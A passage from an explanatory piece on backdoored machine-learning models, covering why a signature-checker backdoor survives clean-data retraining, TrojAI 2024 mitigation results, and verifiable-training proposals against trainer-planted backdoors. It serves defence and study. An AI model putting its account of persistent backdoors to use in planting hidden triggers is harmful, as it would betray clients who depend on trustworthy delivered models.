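Further training on clean data removed Krčo and colleagues' voice backdoor, but reduced the success of Choudhary and colleagues' attack inconsistently. The signature backdoor can survive any amount of such training, because gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the model's output on the training data. The signature checker rejects every ordinary input, so its weights can stay unchanged.

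In TrojAI's 2024 mitigation round, SRI used a second network to correct the suspect model's internal activations on every input, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Triggers then succeeded 7% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 96% for backdoored models and 98% for clean ones. Simple pruning left triggers working 24% of the time and cut clean models' accuracy to 51%. SRI had trained its network on 288 models, half of them with patch triggers, so the result may not hold for other kinds of backdoor. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

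### Limiting the attacker's control

A client can also prevent some of these attacks by taking control away from the trainer. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the client block the random-feature backdoor by supplying the random numbers. Alternatively, several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. The trainer would then have to prove that it used those numbers and followed the agreed procedure. Requiring this proof would also expose a signature checker added before delivery, because the agreed training would not have produced it.

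Such a proof adds overhead and leaves the risk of poison in the agreed data. It also suits only a client who knows how to train the model and just needs someone else's computers. If the client relies on the provider's expertise to choose the training method, there is no agreed procedure to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.
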